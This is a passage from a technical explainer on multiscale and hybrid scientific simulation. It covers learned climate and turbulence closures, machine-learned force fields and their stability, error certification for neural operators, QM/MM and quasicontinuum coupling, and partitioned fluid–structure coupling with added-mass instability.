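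The ten-year runs depended on two rules that limited the network's output, although the rules typically acted on fewer than 0.1% of grid points at any step. The network occasionally predicted slightly negative amounts of water, and one rule set these to zero. Without it, the simulation crashed within days. The other rule kept rates of change within the range in the training data.

Forcing the network to conserve water in every cell kept the model stable but put clouds at the wrong heights. The scheme the network imitates conserves water over a whole column rather than in each cell, because rain falls from one cell into another. Sarauer and colleagues left the constraint out.

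With the network, the simulated ten-year climate was about as good as with the conventional scheme, but not better. After both versions were tuned against observations, the remaining mismatch for January was 0.14 for each. For July it was 0.47 with the network and 0.21 with the conventional scheme. The researchers suspect that the network fitted conditions specific to January, but they haven't yet trained one on July data to check.

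A larger experiment shows how unpredictable online results can be. ClimSim is a public data set from a climate model with a small storm simulation in each column, and ClimSim-Online lets researchers put their trained networks back into that model. About 700 teams competed in 2024 for the best offline score. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, then trained 90 networks using designs from the five winning teams and an older design called U-Net, and ran them online for up to five simulated years.

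In one comparison, every design's offline score improved when the networks received extra inputs, including the rates of change at earlier time steps.

| Design | Online, standard inputs | Online, extra inputs |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | stable | stable |
| Squeezeformer | stable | crashed within ten days |
| ConvNeXt | large temperature drift | lowest temperature error of all |
| Pao Model | stable | one run of three finished |
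| Two recurrent designs | stable | temperature error varied more between runs |

Squeezeformer had the best offline scores. A plausible reason for the crashes is that some of the extra inputs are the network's own recent outputs, which adds another feedback loop, but U-Net had the same loop and did not crash. The random numbers that start the training can also matter. In another configuration, three Pao Model networks differed only in these numbers, and one of them crashed in the fourth year.

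Still, most networks with standard inputs ran stably, which Lin and colleagues consider a milestone.

### Training through the solver

One remedy for a network that fails on states it has helped to produce is to train it on those states. This requires a *differentiable* solver, a program that calculates how a small change in any network weight would alter the simulation many steps later. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) introduced the best-known example, NeuralGCM. Its conventional solver handles large-scale air motion, and a network supplies the effects of clouds, radiation and other unresolved processes.

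NeuralGCM's developers train it against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecast model. According to *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator* (2025), the training runs start at 6 hours and gradually lengthen to 5 days. A 40-year simulation is about 2,900 times longer than the longest of these runs, so training through the solver can miss problems that take weeks to develop.

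Long runs can become unstable. In the original tests, 22 of 37 runs of a version with a coarse 2.8-degree grid stayed stable for 40 years. Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, found that a 1.4-degree version broke down after about four months because its network amplified disturbances in the winds at the three highest levels. They halved the few weights that update those winds and added a correction that holds the average surface pressure fixed. All six edited runs then stayed within broad limits for 20 years, while none of the six unedited runs did so for more than four years. Setting the same weights to zero made the winds grow uncontrollably, and three random changes of the same size also failed.

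The edited model was still unreliable in one of its six runs. Over five years, the typical temperature error at a height of about 1.5 kilometres was 0.5 kelvin in five runs and 1.05 kelvin in the sixth, which developed a persistently cold polar vortex.

The 1.4-degree version's closure is also *stochastic*, meaning that it includes random numbers. Suppose the true heating for a given coarse state is 0 half the time and 10 the other half. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict 5, which never happens. A stochastic closure can produce both 0 and 10. This makes variability and extremes more realistic but, as the breakdown shows, doesn't guarantee stability.

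Later versions simulate rain better. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (Yuval, Langmore and colleagues, 2024) describes training NeuralGCM directly on satellite measurements, which gave more realistic rainfall extremes and daily cycles than conventional models. But *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models* (2026) reports that the two rain-trained versions were less robust over long runs. Three runs of one version stayed stable to the end of 2014, and no runs of the other did.

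### A warmer climate than the training data

A learned model used for climate projections has to work in conditions that nobody has observed. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned or hybrid models, including two versions of NeuralGCM, all trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Given the observed sea surface temperatures, the models reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional model, although some underestimated the warming trend. Their predictions diverged when the researchers raised sea temperatures everywhere by 2 and 4 °C.

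Matching the past is weak evidence here because the models were trained on it. Shaw (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, found that the learned models' temperature trends were still spread two to six times as widely as those of physics-based models. Most of the learned models also correctly showed the stratosphere cooling, although they had no information about carbon dioxide or ozone, the main causes. The organisers had excluded carbon dioxide because a network can infer the date from its steady rise. But sea temperatures also rose over those years, so a network can learn to associate a warm sea with a cold stratosphere and then apply that rule whatever warmed the sea.

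NeuralGCM does fairly well in a separate test reported in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026). Under uniform warming, its global average changes in temperature and rain were similar to those of physics-based models, but its upper-level warming and stratospheric circulation differed. No observations of such a climate exist, so the test measures agreement between models.

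### A turbulence closure on a different flow

The same problem arises in engineering when a closure trained on one shape has to work on another. *Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows* (2026) trained several closures on flow through a duct, where the corners drive a swirling motion. It then ran them without retraining on flow over hills, where the fluid separates from the surface and reattaches.

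The successful closure keeps a physics-derived formula for the Reynolds stresses and uses a network only to adjust its coefficients. Averaged over five hill shapes, its error was 4.6 times smaller than that of the unadjusted formula. Three other learned approaches had errors 10 to 100 times larger than that of the unadjusted formula. One of these was trained through the solver in the same way as the successful closure, so the physical formula seems to explain the difference in accuracy.

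This result is encouraging, but it comes from simple shapes. *The Closure Challenge* (McConkey, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) provides a common benchmark for testing such claims, with hills, a square duct and a hump on a wall. All of these are much simpler than an aircraft near stall.

### Force fields that match the data and still fail

*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (2026) tested five learned force fields on a 149-atom cluster of cadmium selenide coated with chlorine. The force fields took 6 to 65 milliseconds per step, compared with about 20 seconds for density functional theory. One of them, Allegro, had the smallest force errors on held-out data, 12 to 14 meV per ångström, but its simulations were unstable. Adding 95 training examples where its predictions were most uncertain did not fix this. NequIP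 ran for a full nanosecond with no extra data, and MACE became stable after 34 examples were added.

A nanosecond is fairly long for a test of this kind. *MLIPAudit* (2025), a standard test suite, simulates each biomolecule for 100 picoseconds and checks for sudden temperature jumps and drifting hydrogen atoms. The longest protein-folding simulation mentioned earlier covers more than ten million times as much time as one of these runs.

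A stable simulation can also be wrong. Suppose a molecule of 100 atoms has a misfolded shape with a true probability of 10⁻²⁰. The learned model underestimates the energy of that shape by 60 kT, or 0.6 kT per atom, where kT (temperature times Boltzmann's constant) sets the scale of thermal energy. The probability of a shape is proportional to e^(−energy/kT), so the error multiplies the misfolded shape's probability relative to the other shapes by e⁶⁰, about 10²⁶. In the long run, the simulated molecule spends more than 99.999% of its time misfolded. Yet the root-mean-square energy error, measured over the shapes that the real molecule takes, is only 6 × 10⁻⁹ kT.

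Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, prove that such force fields exist for a broad class of systems, with average errors that shrink exponentially as the number of atoms grows. They also construct force fields that match every training example exactly but trap simulations started from those examples for an exponentially long time. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how often ordinary training produces similar force fields.

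Built-in physics removes only some of these failures. If the forces are the slope of an energy, the simulation can't gain energy by moving atoms around a closed loop, but the energy may still be wrong. A network can also be built so that the forces rotate with the molecule. But Ananth and Yue show that, under some assumptions, a small bias per atom can add up as the system grows, until nearly the whole distribution is wrong, even though the error per atom looks the same. This matters for anyone who trains on a few hundred atoms and then simulates a million.

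If the learned energy is within δ of the true energy for *every* arrangement of atoms, the probability of any event is guaranteed to differ from its true value by at most 1 − e^(−2δ/kT). For the 149-atom cluster at room temperature, an error of 1 meV per atom could add up to 5.8 kT, which gives a useless bound of 0.99999. A bound of 1% would require an error below about 0.13 meV for the whole cluster. To rule out false wells, it is enough for the learned energy to be accurate on typical arrangements and never far too low anywhere else, although a simulation could still get stuck behind a false barrier.

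### What can be proved about a trained network

Surrogates now have computable error bounds. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) puts the network's output into the equation it should satisfy and calculates how far the two sides can differ at any point, including between grid points. It then multiplies this difference, called the *residual*, by a constant that measures how much a residual can change the solution, which gives the error bound.

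For the one-dimensional Poisson equation −u″ = a on an interval of length 1, with u = 0 at both ends, the error in an approximate solution is at most one-eighth of the largest residual plus any mismatch at the ends. Hsiang and colleagues proved that their network's residual never exceeds 0.1105 for a particular input a. This contributes 0.0138 to the error bound, and the mismatch at the ends raises the bound to 0.0162. The actual error was 0.0031.

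| Equation | Actual error | Proven bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.0031 | 0.016 | 5 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.0049 | 0.37 | 76 |
| Burgers (root-mean-square) | 0.0024 | 1.02 | 430 |
| Helmholtz | 0.0007 | 18 | 26,000 |

The Helmholtz equation describes steady vibration, and the test is near resonance, where a tiny residual could in principle cause a huge error. The residual bounds are tight. Nearly all the slack in the error bound comes from the constant that relates residual size to error size, because it must hold for the worst possible residual of a given size.

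Each of these bounds covers one input function. To cover a region, Hsiang and colleagues also bound how far the network's output can move when the input changes by up to 0.001 at every point, with a limit on its slope. Their best bounds were 1.4 to 7.5 times the range found by random sampling. Combined with a bound on how far the true solution moves, this would extend an error guarantee to a small neighbourhood of each input. But the slack grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they did not attempt it for an eight-layer weather network with 572.5 million parameters. For that network they proved that one six-hour forecast is nowhere above 47.24 °C in a region covering California, which limits the forecast but not the actual temperature. (The proofs don't yet account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.)

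A learned cloud scheme is harder still to check, because there is no known equation in the coarse variables that its output can be substituted into. Its output is compared with a finer simulation instead. More training data can't remove the error caused by discarding variables.

Suppose a proof bounds a component's error per step by δ. Whether the coupled simulation's total error also stays bounded depends on g, the factor by which each step multiplies existing errors. If g is at most 0.99 and δ is 0.001, the total error never exceeds δ/(1 − g) = 0.1, however long the run. But the proof of δ must cover every state within 0.1 of the true ones, since the simulation may visit any of them. Heat conduction with fixed boundary temperatures can keep g below 1 because it damps errors.

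Chaotic systems amplify errors. Hsiang and colleagues ran a network for 25 steps on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos, feeding each output back in. The residual, which measures how far the output is from satisfying the equation, stayed below 10 for eight steps and then jumped to around 100,000 as sharp ripples formed. Their upper and lower bounds on the residual stayed within 15% of each other throughout, so the calculation reliably detected the failure. It could not give a useful bound on the solution's error, because the constant that converts a residual bound into an error bound grows exponentially with time.

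## Joining quantum, atomic and continuum models in one simulation

A learned force field avoids quantum calculations by approximating their results. An older approach uses quantum calculations only where electrons matter most. When an enzyme speeds up a reaction, bonds form and break among a few dozen atoms, but thousands of surrounding atoms affect how easily this happens. In 1976, Arieh Warshel and Michael Levitt modeled the reacting atoms with quantum mechanics (QM) and the rest with molecular mechanics (MM), a classical force field that treats atoms as balls with fixed charges, joined by springs. This combination, *QM/MM*, is a form of concurrent coupling. Warshel and Levitt shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Martin Karplus for models of this kind.

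### Adding up the energy

Call the quantum region "inner" and its surroundings "outer". The additive formula for the total energy is

E = E_QM(inner) + E_MM(outer) + E(interaction between inner and outer)

The subtractive formula is

E = E_QM(inner) + E_MM(inner and outer together) − E_MM(inner)

The subtractive formula applies the classical model to the whole system, then replaces the classical energy of the inner region with the quantum energy. *Reproducibility of QM/MM Calculations for the SARS-CoV‑2 Main Protease* points out that this formula works with any existing quantum and classical programs. The additive formula, however, doesn't need classical spring constants for the inner region. *On the Difference Between Additive and Subtractive QM/MM Calculations* (Cao and Ryde, 2018) shows that the two formulas should in principle give the same result.

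The treatment of the electric interaction between the regions matters more. In *mechanical embedding*, the quantum program treats the inner region as if in a vacuum, and the classical model supplies all the forces between the regions. In *electrostatic embedding*, the quantum calculation includes the charges of the outer atoms, so the inner electrons shift in response. Most biomolecular simulations use electrostatic embedding. The outer charges usually stay fixed, however, so the outer region can't respond in the same way.

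### Errors at the boundary

If the boundary cuts a chemical bond, the atom on the quantum side is left with an unpaired electron. Chemists usually cap it with a hydrogen that isn't in the real molecule, called a *link atom*. A carbon–hydrogen bond is about 1.1 ångströms long and a carbon–carbon bond about 1.5, so the link atom sits only about 0.4 ångströms from the classical atom it replaces. That atom's charge pulls much too hard on the nearby electrons and over-polarises them. To reduce this, modellers often delete the nearest classical charges or spread them over atoms farther away.

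Electrons can also collect on positive classical charges, because the classical atoms have no electrons to repel them. *QM/MM Molecular Dynamics Studies of Metal Binding Proteins* describes the usual remedy of weakening the attraction at short range.

Neither correction lets electrons cross the boundary. The modeller fixes the inner region's total charge at the start, although in a real protein some charge may flow between the reacting molecules and their surroundings.

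Another problem is that molecules move between the quantum and classical regions. If a reaction happens in water, the water molecules modelled with quantum mechanics drift away from it, and classically modelled ones take their place. Adaptive methods relabel molecules as they move, but the two models give different energies and forces for the same arrangement, so the energy and forces can jump when a molecule is relabelled. A common remedy is to switch each molecule between models gradually. According to *Improvement of Performance, Stability and Continuity*, some adaptive methods still have jumps even then.

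*The adaptive buffered force QM/MM method* describes an alternative that mixes forces instead of energies. The program does the quantum calculation on a larger region than it needs and discards the forces on the outermost atoms, where the boundary distorts them most. The drawback is that the remaining forces no longer come from a single energy, so the simulation may gain or lose energy and needs a thermostat to hold its temperature.

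### An enzyme barrier that fell by a third

Catechol O-methyltransferase is a human enzyme that helps regulate dopamine by attaching a methyl group to it. In *How Large Should the QM Region Be in QM/MM Calculations?*, Kulik, Zhang and colleagues (2015) computed the energy barrier for this reaction with ten quantum regions, from 64 atoms to 940. The smallest region contained only the reacting molecules and a magnesium ion. They built the larger ones by adding the protein's residues (its building blocks), nearest first.

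| Quantum region | Atoms | Barrier (kcal/mol) | Reaction energy (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactants only | 64 | 24 | slightly above 0 |
| 13 nearest residues | 268 | 18.9 | −4.6 |
| 56 nearest residues | 940 | 15.9 | −11.2 |
| 11 selected residues | 214 | 15.2 | −9.7 |
| 16 selected residues | 296 | 16.2 | −10.8 |

The computed energy barrier settled near 16 kcal/mol only when the quantum region had about 500 to 600 atoms, roughly ten times the usual size. The measured free-energy barrier is 18 kcal/mol, and Kulik and colleagues expected the energy barrier to be slightly lower. At room temperature, a barrier 8 kcal/mol too high makes the predicted reaction about 700,000 times too slow.

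Link atoms can't explain the error in the smallest region, because its boundary cuts no bonds. The main cause was that charge could not cross the boundary. With only the reactants in the quantum region, the molecule that receives the methyl group had a charge of about −0.25. In the large regions, it drew electrons from its surroundings and reached −0.75, so it attracted the positive methyl group more strongly.

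To find which residues mattered, Kulik and colleagues removed the reacting molecules from the largest model and looked for residues whose charge changed. Sixteen residues chosen this way reproduced the 940-atom result to within 0.4 kcal/mol. The set included some residues a chemist would not have picked and left out one known to take part in the chemistry. This method still requires a few very large calculations first.

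These calculations started from one snapshot of the protein and used one approximation for the electrons, so a stable answer may still be wrong. *Computational Investigation of the Interplay of Substrate Positioning and Reactivity* reports that published free-energy barriers for this enzyme range from 3 to 30 kcal/mol.

A quantum region that is too small can also reverse a conclusion. *How Many Conformations of Enzymes Should Be Sampled for DFT/MM Calculations?* compares two reactions in an enzyme that prefers to remove fluorine rather than chlorine. With a small quantum region, the barriers were 20.1 kcal/mol for fluorine and 7.7 for chlorine, which wrongly favors chlorine. Adding three residues to the region changed the barriers to 11.4 and 14.5. For another enzyme, *Systematically Improvable and Locality Accelerated Enzymatic Reactivity Modeling* reports that the energies came within 1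 kcal/mol of their final values only when the region had more than 431 atoms. No one size is always safe, since different properties of the same molecule can need different regions.

### Learned force fields in classical surroundings

A learned force field can replace the quantum calculation in the inner region. *Enabling Biomolecular Simulations with Neural Network Potentials in GROMACS* (2026) adds this option to GROMACS, a widely used molecular dynamics program. The implementation uses the additive formula with mechanical embedding, so the surroundings push and pull on the inner atoms but don't change how the network calculates their energy.

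Electrostatic embedding is harder, because the network needs a description of the charges outside. *A Hybrid Message-Passing and Electric-Field Representation for Electrostatic QM/MM Embedding* (2026) points out a gap in two earlier schemes, one based on the electric potential at each inner atom and the other on the electric field. If equal positive charges sit at the same distance on opposite sides of an atom, their fields cancel at the atom. A network that receives only the field then gets the same input as in a vacuum, although the charges still distort the electrons. The new scheme supplies the potential, the field and the field's gradient, and includes nearby classical atoms in the network.

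However, better inputs don't remove the boundary. If the training calculations kept the inner region's charge fixed, they contain no examples of charge leaving that region for the network to learn from.

### From atoms to a continuum

The *quasicontinuum method*, which Ellad Tadmor, Michael Ortiz and Rob Phillips introduced in 1996, joins atoms to a continuum. It starts from a crystal described atom by atom and keeps only some of the atoms as independent variables. Near a defect it keeps every atom. Farther away it keeps a few representative atoms and interpolates the positions of the rest. The total energy is then roughly

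E ≈ n₁E₁ + n₂E₂ + n₃E₃ + …

where Eᵢ is the energy of representative atom i and nᵢ is the number of atoms it stands for. Far from the defect, the method calculates Eᵢ for an infinite crystal with the same strain everywhere, a shortcut called the Cauchy–Born rule. Unlike the beam formula, it doesn't need a measured stiffness, because the forces between atoms determine it.

*An Overview of Multiscale Simulations of Materials*, by Lu and Kaxiras, describes a simulation of dislocations running into a grain boundary in aluminium. The simulation needed about 10,000 variables, compared with 10 million for a fully atomic model.

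### Ghost forces in a perfect crystal

The join between the two descriptions can put a net force on atoms that should have none. Suppose a row of equally spaced atoms has springs connecting each atom to its first and second neighbours. At rest, the first-neighbour springs push, and each second-neighbour spring pulls with force p.

The atoms are numbered from left to right. Atoms up to 0 use the atomic model, and atoms from 1 onwards use the continuum model. Each atom contributes half the energy of every spring attached to it. In the atomic region, the energy calculation uses the true distance from an atom to its second neighbour. In the continuum region, it uses only the gap beside the atom and treats the second neighbour as twice as far away.

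This assumption doubles a spring's pull. When a gap widens by a small amount, the assumed spring lengthens by twice as much, so a whole spring pulls the gap's ends together with force 2p, and a half share pulls with p. Deep inside the continuum, both atoms beside a gap contribute a half share, so the pull is 2p. In the gap between atoms 0 and 1, only atom 1 contributes, so the pull is p. The true springs from −1 to 1 and from 0 to 2 also cross the interface. Only the left-hand atom of each contributes its half share, so each spring pulls with p/2.

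Now add up the pulls on each atom. The pushes from first neighbours cancel everywhere, so we can leave them out.

| Atom | Pull to the left | Pull to the right | Net force to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | p | p | 0 |
| −1 | p | p/2 | −p/2 |
| 0 | p | 3p/2 | +p/2 |
| 1 | 3p/2 | 2p | +p/2 |
| 2 | 5p/2 | 2p | −p/2 |
| 3 | 2p | 2p | 0 |

The four nonzero values are *ghost forces*. They add up to zero but still distort the crystal. If first-neighbour springs have stiffness k and we ignore the stiffness of the others, the gap between −1 and 0 widens by p/(2k) and the gap between 1 and 2 narrows by the same amount. For the Lennard-Jones force law, a standard simple model of atoms that attract at a distance and repel when close, p/(2k) is about 0.06% of the spacing. For comparison, ordinary structural steel starts to bend permanently at a strain of about 0.12%.

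*An Analysis of the Effect of Ghost Force Oscillation on Quasicontinuum Error* (Dobson and Luskin, 2008) proves that, in a chain with spacing h, the resulting error in the atoms' positions shrinks in proportion to h. The error in the strain at the interface doesn't shrink with h, although it fades within a short distance. The positions can therefore be nearly right while the strain beside the interface is wrong, much as homogenization gives the right temperature but misses the steep gradients in the poor conductors.

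### Repairs and what they give up

One repair is to rewrite the energy of the springs near the interface so that the forces cancel. The *quasi-nonlocal* method does this for second neighbours. *Energy-based ghost force removing techniques for the quasicontinuum method* (2009) reports tests that also included third-neighbour forces. The quasi-nonlocal method's error was generally smaller than the original method's but did not go to zero, while two more elaborate methods removed the error. *Consistent Energy-Based Atomistic/Continuum Coupling for Two-Body Potentials in One and Two Dimensions* (2010) gives an energy without ghost forces, but only for forces that act between pairs of atoms. Such forces describe metals poorly.

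*Force-based* coupling takes the force on each atom entirely from one model, instead of deriving all the forces from a single energy. Both models give zero force in a perfect crystal, so there are no ghost forces. But without an energy, the modeller can't compare two arrangements to see which is more stable. In *Analysis of a Force-Based Quasicontinuum Approximation*, Dobson and Luskin proved that the equations for a Lennard-Jones chain have a unique solution almost up to the load at which the chain breaks.

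In two dimensions, switching sharply between force rules makes the simulated crystal unstable at some strains at which the atomic model remains stable. Li, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Theory-based Benchmarking of the Blended Force-Based Quasicontinuum Method*, blended the two rules gradually, which almost removed this discrepancy. For a chain of N atoms, the blending region has to be much wider than N^(1/5) atoms to guarantee stability. N^(1/5) is about 16 for a million atoms, though the theorem doesn't give the constant that multiplies it. Their two-dimensional result depends on a conjecture that they had proved only in a special case.

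Blending energies is safer in one respect, because it keeps a single energy, but it spreads the ghost forces over more atoms instead of removing them. *Atomistic/Continuum Blending with Ghost Force Correction* (Ortner and Zhang, 2014) calculates the ghost forces in the undeformed crystal and subtracts them. The remaining ghost forces grow with the strain at the interface, which is small if the interface is far from the defect. The table shows how much this correction helps for a small defect, such as a missing atom. It gives the factor by which the paper's bound on the strain error falls when the number of variables grows a hundredfold.

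| Method | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms only, in a block with fixed edges | 10 | 10 |
| Blended energies | 10 | 2.2 |
| Blended energies, ghost forces subtracted | 100 | 46 |

In three dimensions, plain energy blending improves more slowly than a model with no continuum region. Ortner and Zhang's two-dimensional tests, one with two atoms missing and one with eleven, agreed with the predicted rates, although for the larger defect the rates appeared only in fairly fine calculations. The corrected method improved as fast as force blending.

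The bounds assume a simple crystal with one atom per repeating unit, but silicon has two. Ortner and Zhang argue that plain energy blending can't be made to converge for crystals like silicon. They expect the correction to work for them but had not proved it. As in homogenization, the bounds also contain constants of unknown size.

### A crack through three models

Simulating a crack in silicon requires quantum, atomic and continuum models. Stretching a large piece of material stores the energy that drives the crack, but the crack advances by breaking bonds at its tip. In the late 1990s, Farid Abraham, Jeremy Broughton, Noam Bernstein and Efthimios Kaxiras simulated this process with all three models running together. Lu and Kaxiras give the details.

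| Region | Model | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Crack tip | tight binding, a simplified quantum method | about 280 atoms |
| Around the crack | classical force field | 1,032,192 atoms |
| Farther away | finite elements | 258,048 mesh points in each region |

The slab was only 11 ångströms thick, but the simulation repeated it in that direction. Computing the forces once took 1.5 seconds for the 280 quantum atoms and 1.8 seconds for the million classical ones.

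To join the atoms to the finite elements, the researchers shrank the mesh until each mesh point at the interface matched one atom. For interactions across the interface, they gave each side's model half the weight. To join the classical and quantum regions, they capped the cut bonds with invented atoms called *silogens*, which behave mechanically like silicon but form only one bond, like hydrogen. Philosophers have since discussed silogens when asking whether large-scale behaviour reduces to small-scale physics. All the regions moved together under one total energy, and every ten steps the program moved the quantum region to keep it at the tip.

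The slab broke when stretched by about 1.5%. The crack reached 85% of the speed of surface waves in silicon and left an increasingly rough surface behind it.

Abraham and colleagues checked the joins by looking for sound waves bouncing off them. They saw no reflection where atoms met finite elements and no obvious discontinuity where the quantum and classical regions met. Lu and Kaxiras call the coupling seamless, though Kaxiras helped to build it. *Coupling of Length Scales and Atomistic Simulation of MEMS Resonators* reports that waves pass fairly smoothly but that a small mismatch remains, because finite elements spread energy evenly while silicon concentrates it in bonds and nuclei. The absence of visible reflections is weak evidence about the crack's speed or the load at which it starts.

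Another group treated up to 100,000 silicon atoms with quantum mechanics, so it did not have to join different models. *Large-scale electronic-structure theory and nanoscale defects formed in cleavage process of silicon* reports a crack speed of about 2 kilometres per second, compared with a measured 2.3 ± 0.3.

Silogens work because two particular atoms share the electrons in each silicon bond. In a metal such as the steel in our beam, the bonding electrons are spread over many atoms, so capping individual bonds doesn't work.

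Learned force fields can avoid this problem because a simulation can join two of them without handling electrons. Birks, Swinburne and Kermode (2025), in *Efficient and Accurate Spatial Mixing of Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, used a slow learned model near a defect and a fast one elsewhere. They fitted the fast model to the slow one and made the two agree closely on stiffness. For a missing atom moving through 8,000 silicon atoms, the mixed simulation gave an energy barrier of 0.0548 electronvolts, compared with 0.0543 for the slow model alone, and ran about five times faster.

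The fast silicon model had a typical energy error of 0.21 meV in hot but intact crystal. Its error was 2,023 meV across the full set of quantum data, which includes many other atomic arrangements. The region simulated with the slower model therefore has to follow the defect, as it did when Birks and colleagues tracked moving defects in iron and tungsten. If a new defect formed outside that region, its forces would come from the fast model, which was never fitted to that defect.

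## Coupling separate simulators in time

In the silicon crack simulation, the quantum, atomic and continuum regions shared one total energy and moved together. Engineers often can't do this, because they have to join finished programs that different teams wrote for different purposes. An aircraft company may have one program for the air flow and another for the bending of the wing. Engineers can keep such programs separate and exchange data between them as they run, which is called *partitioned coupling*, or *co-simulation*.

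### Who sends what, and when

When a fluid program and a structure program are coupled, the structure program usually sends motion and the fluid program sends forces back. The example code in *Introduction to preCICE* shows the fluid program's half of the cycle. The fluid program reads the displacements of the surface, advances the flow by one time step, computes the forces on the surface and writes them out. The structure program then reads the forces, advances by the same time step and writes new displacements.

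Between exchanges, each program needs an assumption about the other's output. The simplest assumption is that this output stays the same, so the program holds the last received value constant.

Coupled models can be solved in three ways. A *monolithic* solver solves all the equations together in one program. *Loose* coupling keeps the programs separate and runs each one once per time step. *Iterated* coupling also keeps them separate, but repeats each step with updated values until their results agree.

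We can compare these on the two metal blocks from earlier, with one program for each block. The temperature x of the block with the thermometer follows x′ = −x + y, and the temperature y of the hidden block follows y′ = x − 2y. They start at x = 1 and y = 0. Each program solves its own equation exactly but holds the other block's temperature constant during a step. Solving both equations together gives x = 0.514 at time 1.

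| Schedule | x after one step of 1 | x after ten steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loose, both programs at once | 0.368 | 0.512 |
| Loose, hidden block first | 0.641 | 0.528 |
| Iterated, holding the end-of-step values | 0.506 | 0.516 |

Each program is exact on its own, so all the error comes from the coupling. With the long step, changing which program runs first moves the answer from 0.37 to 0.64. Iteration removes most of this error but not all, because the real temperatures change during the step.

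### Checking the energy

An engineer who doesn't know the true answer can still check whether the interface conserves energy by comparing, at each step, the heat that leaves the first block in one program with the heat that enters the second block in the other. With a step of 1 in the first schedule, 0.632 units leave and 0.716 arrive, so the interface has created extra heat equal to 8% of the starting heat. With a step of 0.1, the first exchange creates only 0.015%. For a fluid and a structure, the engineer compares the work on each side, which is force times distance moved.

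This is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure the error in the answer. The iterated schedule with a step of 1 gets x nearly right but loses 13% of the heat. If the first program runs first and sends the total heat it gave up instead of its temperature, the energy balances exactly, but x is still wrong at 0.368.

### A light wall in a heavy fluid

Shorter steps fix the blocks, but they can't fix every coupled system. Anyone who pushes a ball through water has to push some water along with it, so the ball accelerates as if it were heavier. The extra is the *added mass*. For a structure of mass m_s, with added mass m_a and an outside force f, the acceleration a satisfies

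m_s a = f − m_a a

If m_s = 1, m_a = 2 and f = 3, a monolithic solver finds a = 3/(1 + 2) = 1. In partitioned coupling, the fluid program calculates its resistance from the last acceleration it received, so

new a = (f − m_a × old a) / m_s

Starting from 0, this gives 3, −3, 9, −15 and so on. Each exchange multiplies the error by −m_a/m_s, which here is −2. The time step doesn't appear in this factor, so a shorter step only means more multiplications per simulated second.

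Iterated coupling can use *relaxation*, which moves only a fraction ω of the way from the old value to the newly computed one. Each exchange then multiplies the error by 1 − ω(1 + m_a/m_s). With m_a/m_s = 2 and ω = 1/3, this factor is zero, and the calculation goes from 0 to the correct answer, 1, in a single exchange. At this mass ratio, the calculation converges for any ω between 0 and 2/3.

### Blood in an artery

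Causin, Gerbeau and Nobile, in *Added-mass effect in the design of partitioned algorithms for fluid-structure problems*, worked out the condition for a simplified artery, an elastic tube full of incompressible fluid without viscosity. They proved that one standard loosely coupled scheme is unstable, whatever the time step, if

ρ_s h < ρ_f μ, where μ = L / (π tanh(πR/L))

Here ρ_s and h are the density and thickness of the wall, ρ_f is the density of blood, and L and R are the length and radius of the vessel. The left side is the wall's mass per unit area and the right side is the largest added mass per unit area. For a radius of 1 centimetre, the wall has to be at least this heavy:

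| Vessel length | Minimum wall mass per square centimetre |
|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.7 g |
| 6 cm | 3.98 g |
| 10 cm | 10.46 g |

A real artery wall one millimetre thick has only about 0.11 grams per square centimetre, which is 36 times too light for the 6-centimetre vessel. (The paper lists 1.1 grams, apparently a misprint, but even that is too light.)

The tube's length matters because the fluid program treats the blood as incompressible. When the wall bulges, blood has to move along the tube at once to fill the space, and a longer tube means more blood to move. The pulse in an artery still travels at a finite speed, because it comes from the fluid and the wall acting together. Shorter steps don't help, because the pressure in the fluid program responds instantly over the whole length. In a compressible fluid, a pressure change travels only a limited distance in one step, so shorter steps do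 reduce the added mass. Air is also very light compared with a wing, and loose coupling works well for many aircraft problems.

Causin and colleagues tested the 6-centimetre vessel in simulations of up to three seconds. With time steps of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ seconds, the calculation was stable for a wall of 3.98 grams per square centimetre and unstable for one of 3.97. Stability was slightly worse with a step of 10⁻³ seconds. Earlier simulations with the full nonlinear equations had given nearly the same threshold, which is good evidence that the simple model captures the main cause.

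For very short steps, the error factor in their scheme approaches −m_a/m_s, as in the toy calculation. With a wall of 3.0 grams, the factor is about −1.33, and an error grows a millionfold in about 50 steps. That takes 5 milliseconds of simulated time with the 10⁻⁴-second step and half a millisecond with the 10⁻⁵-second step. A heavier wall can still be unstable if it is very stiff, but a shorter time step removes that instability.

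### What iteration costs

Solving the fluid and wall equations together at each step, with an implicit time-stepping method, is stable for any time step. Partitioned programs can reach the same solution by iterating, but they converge slowly when the wall is light. The iteration converges only if the relaxation factor ω is below about 0.86 for the 3.0-gram wall and about 0.054 for the real artery wall. Fine ripples in the wall move very little blood and would converge fastest with ω near 1, but the same small ω has to be used for them as for the longest wave. For the real artery wall, reducing every error a millionfold therefore takes about 250 iterations per time step.

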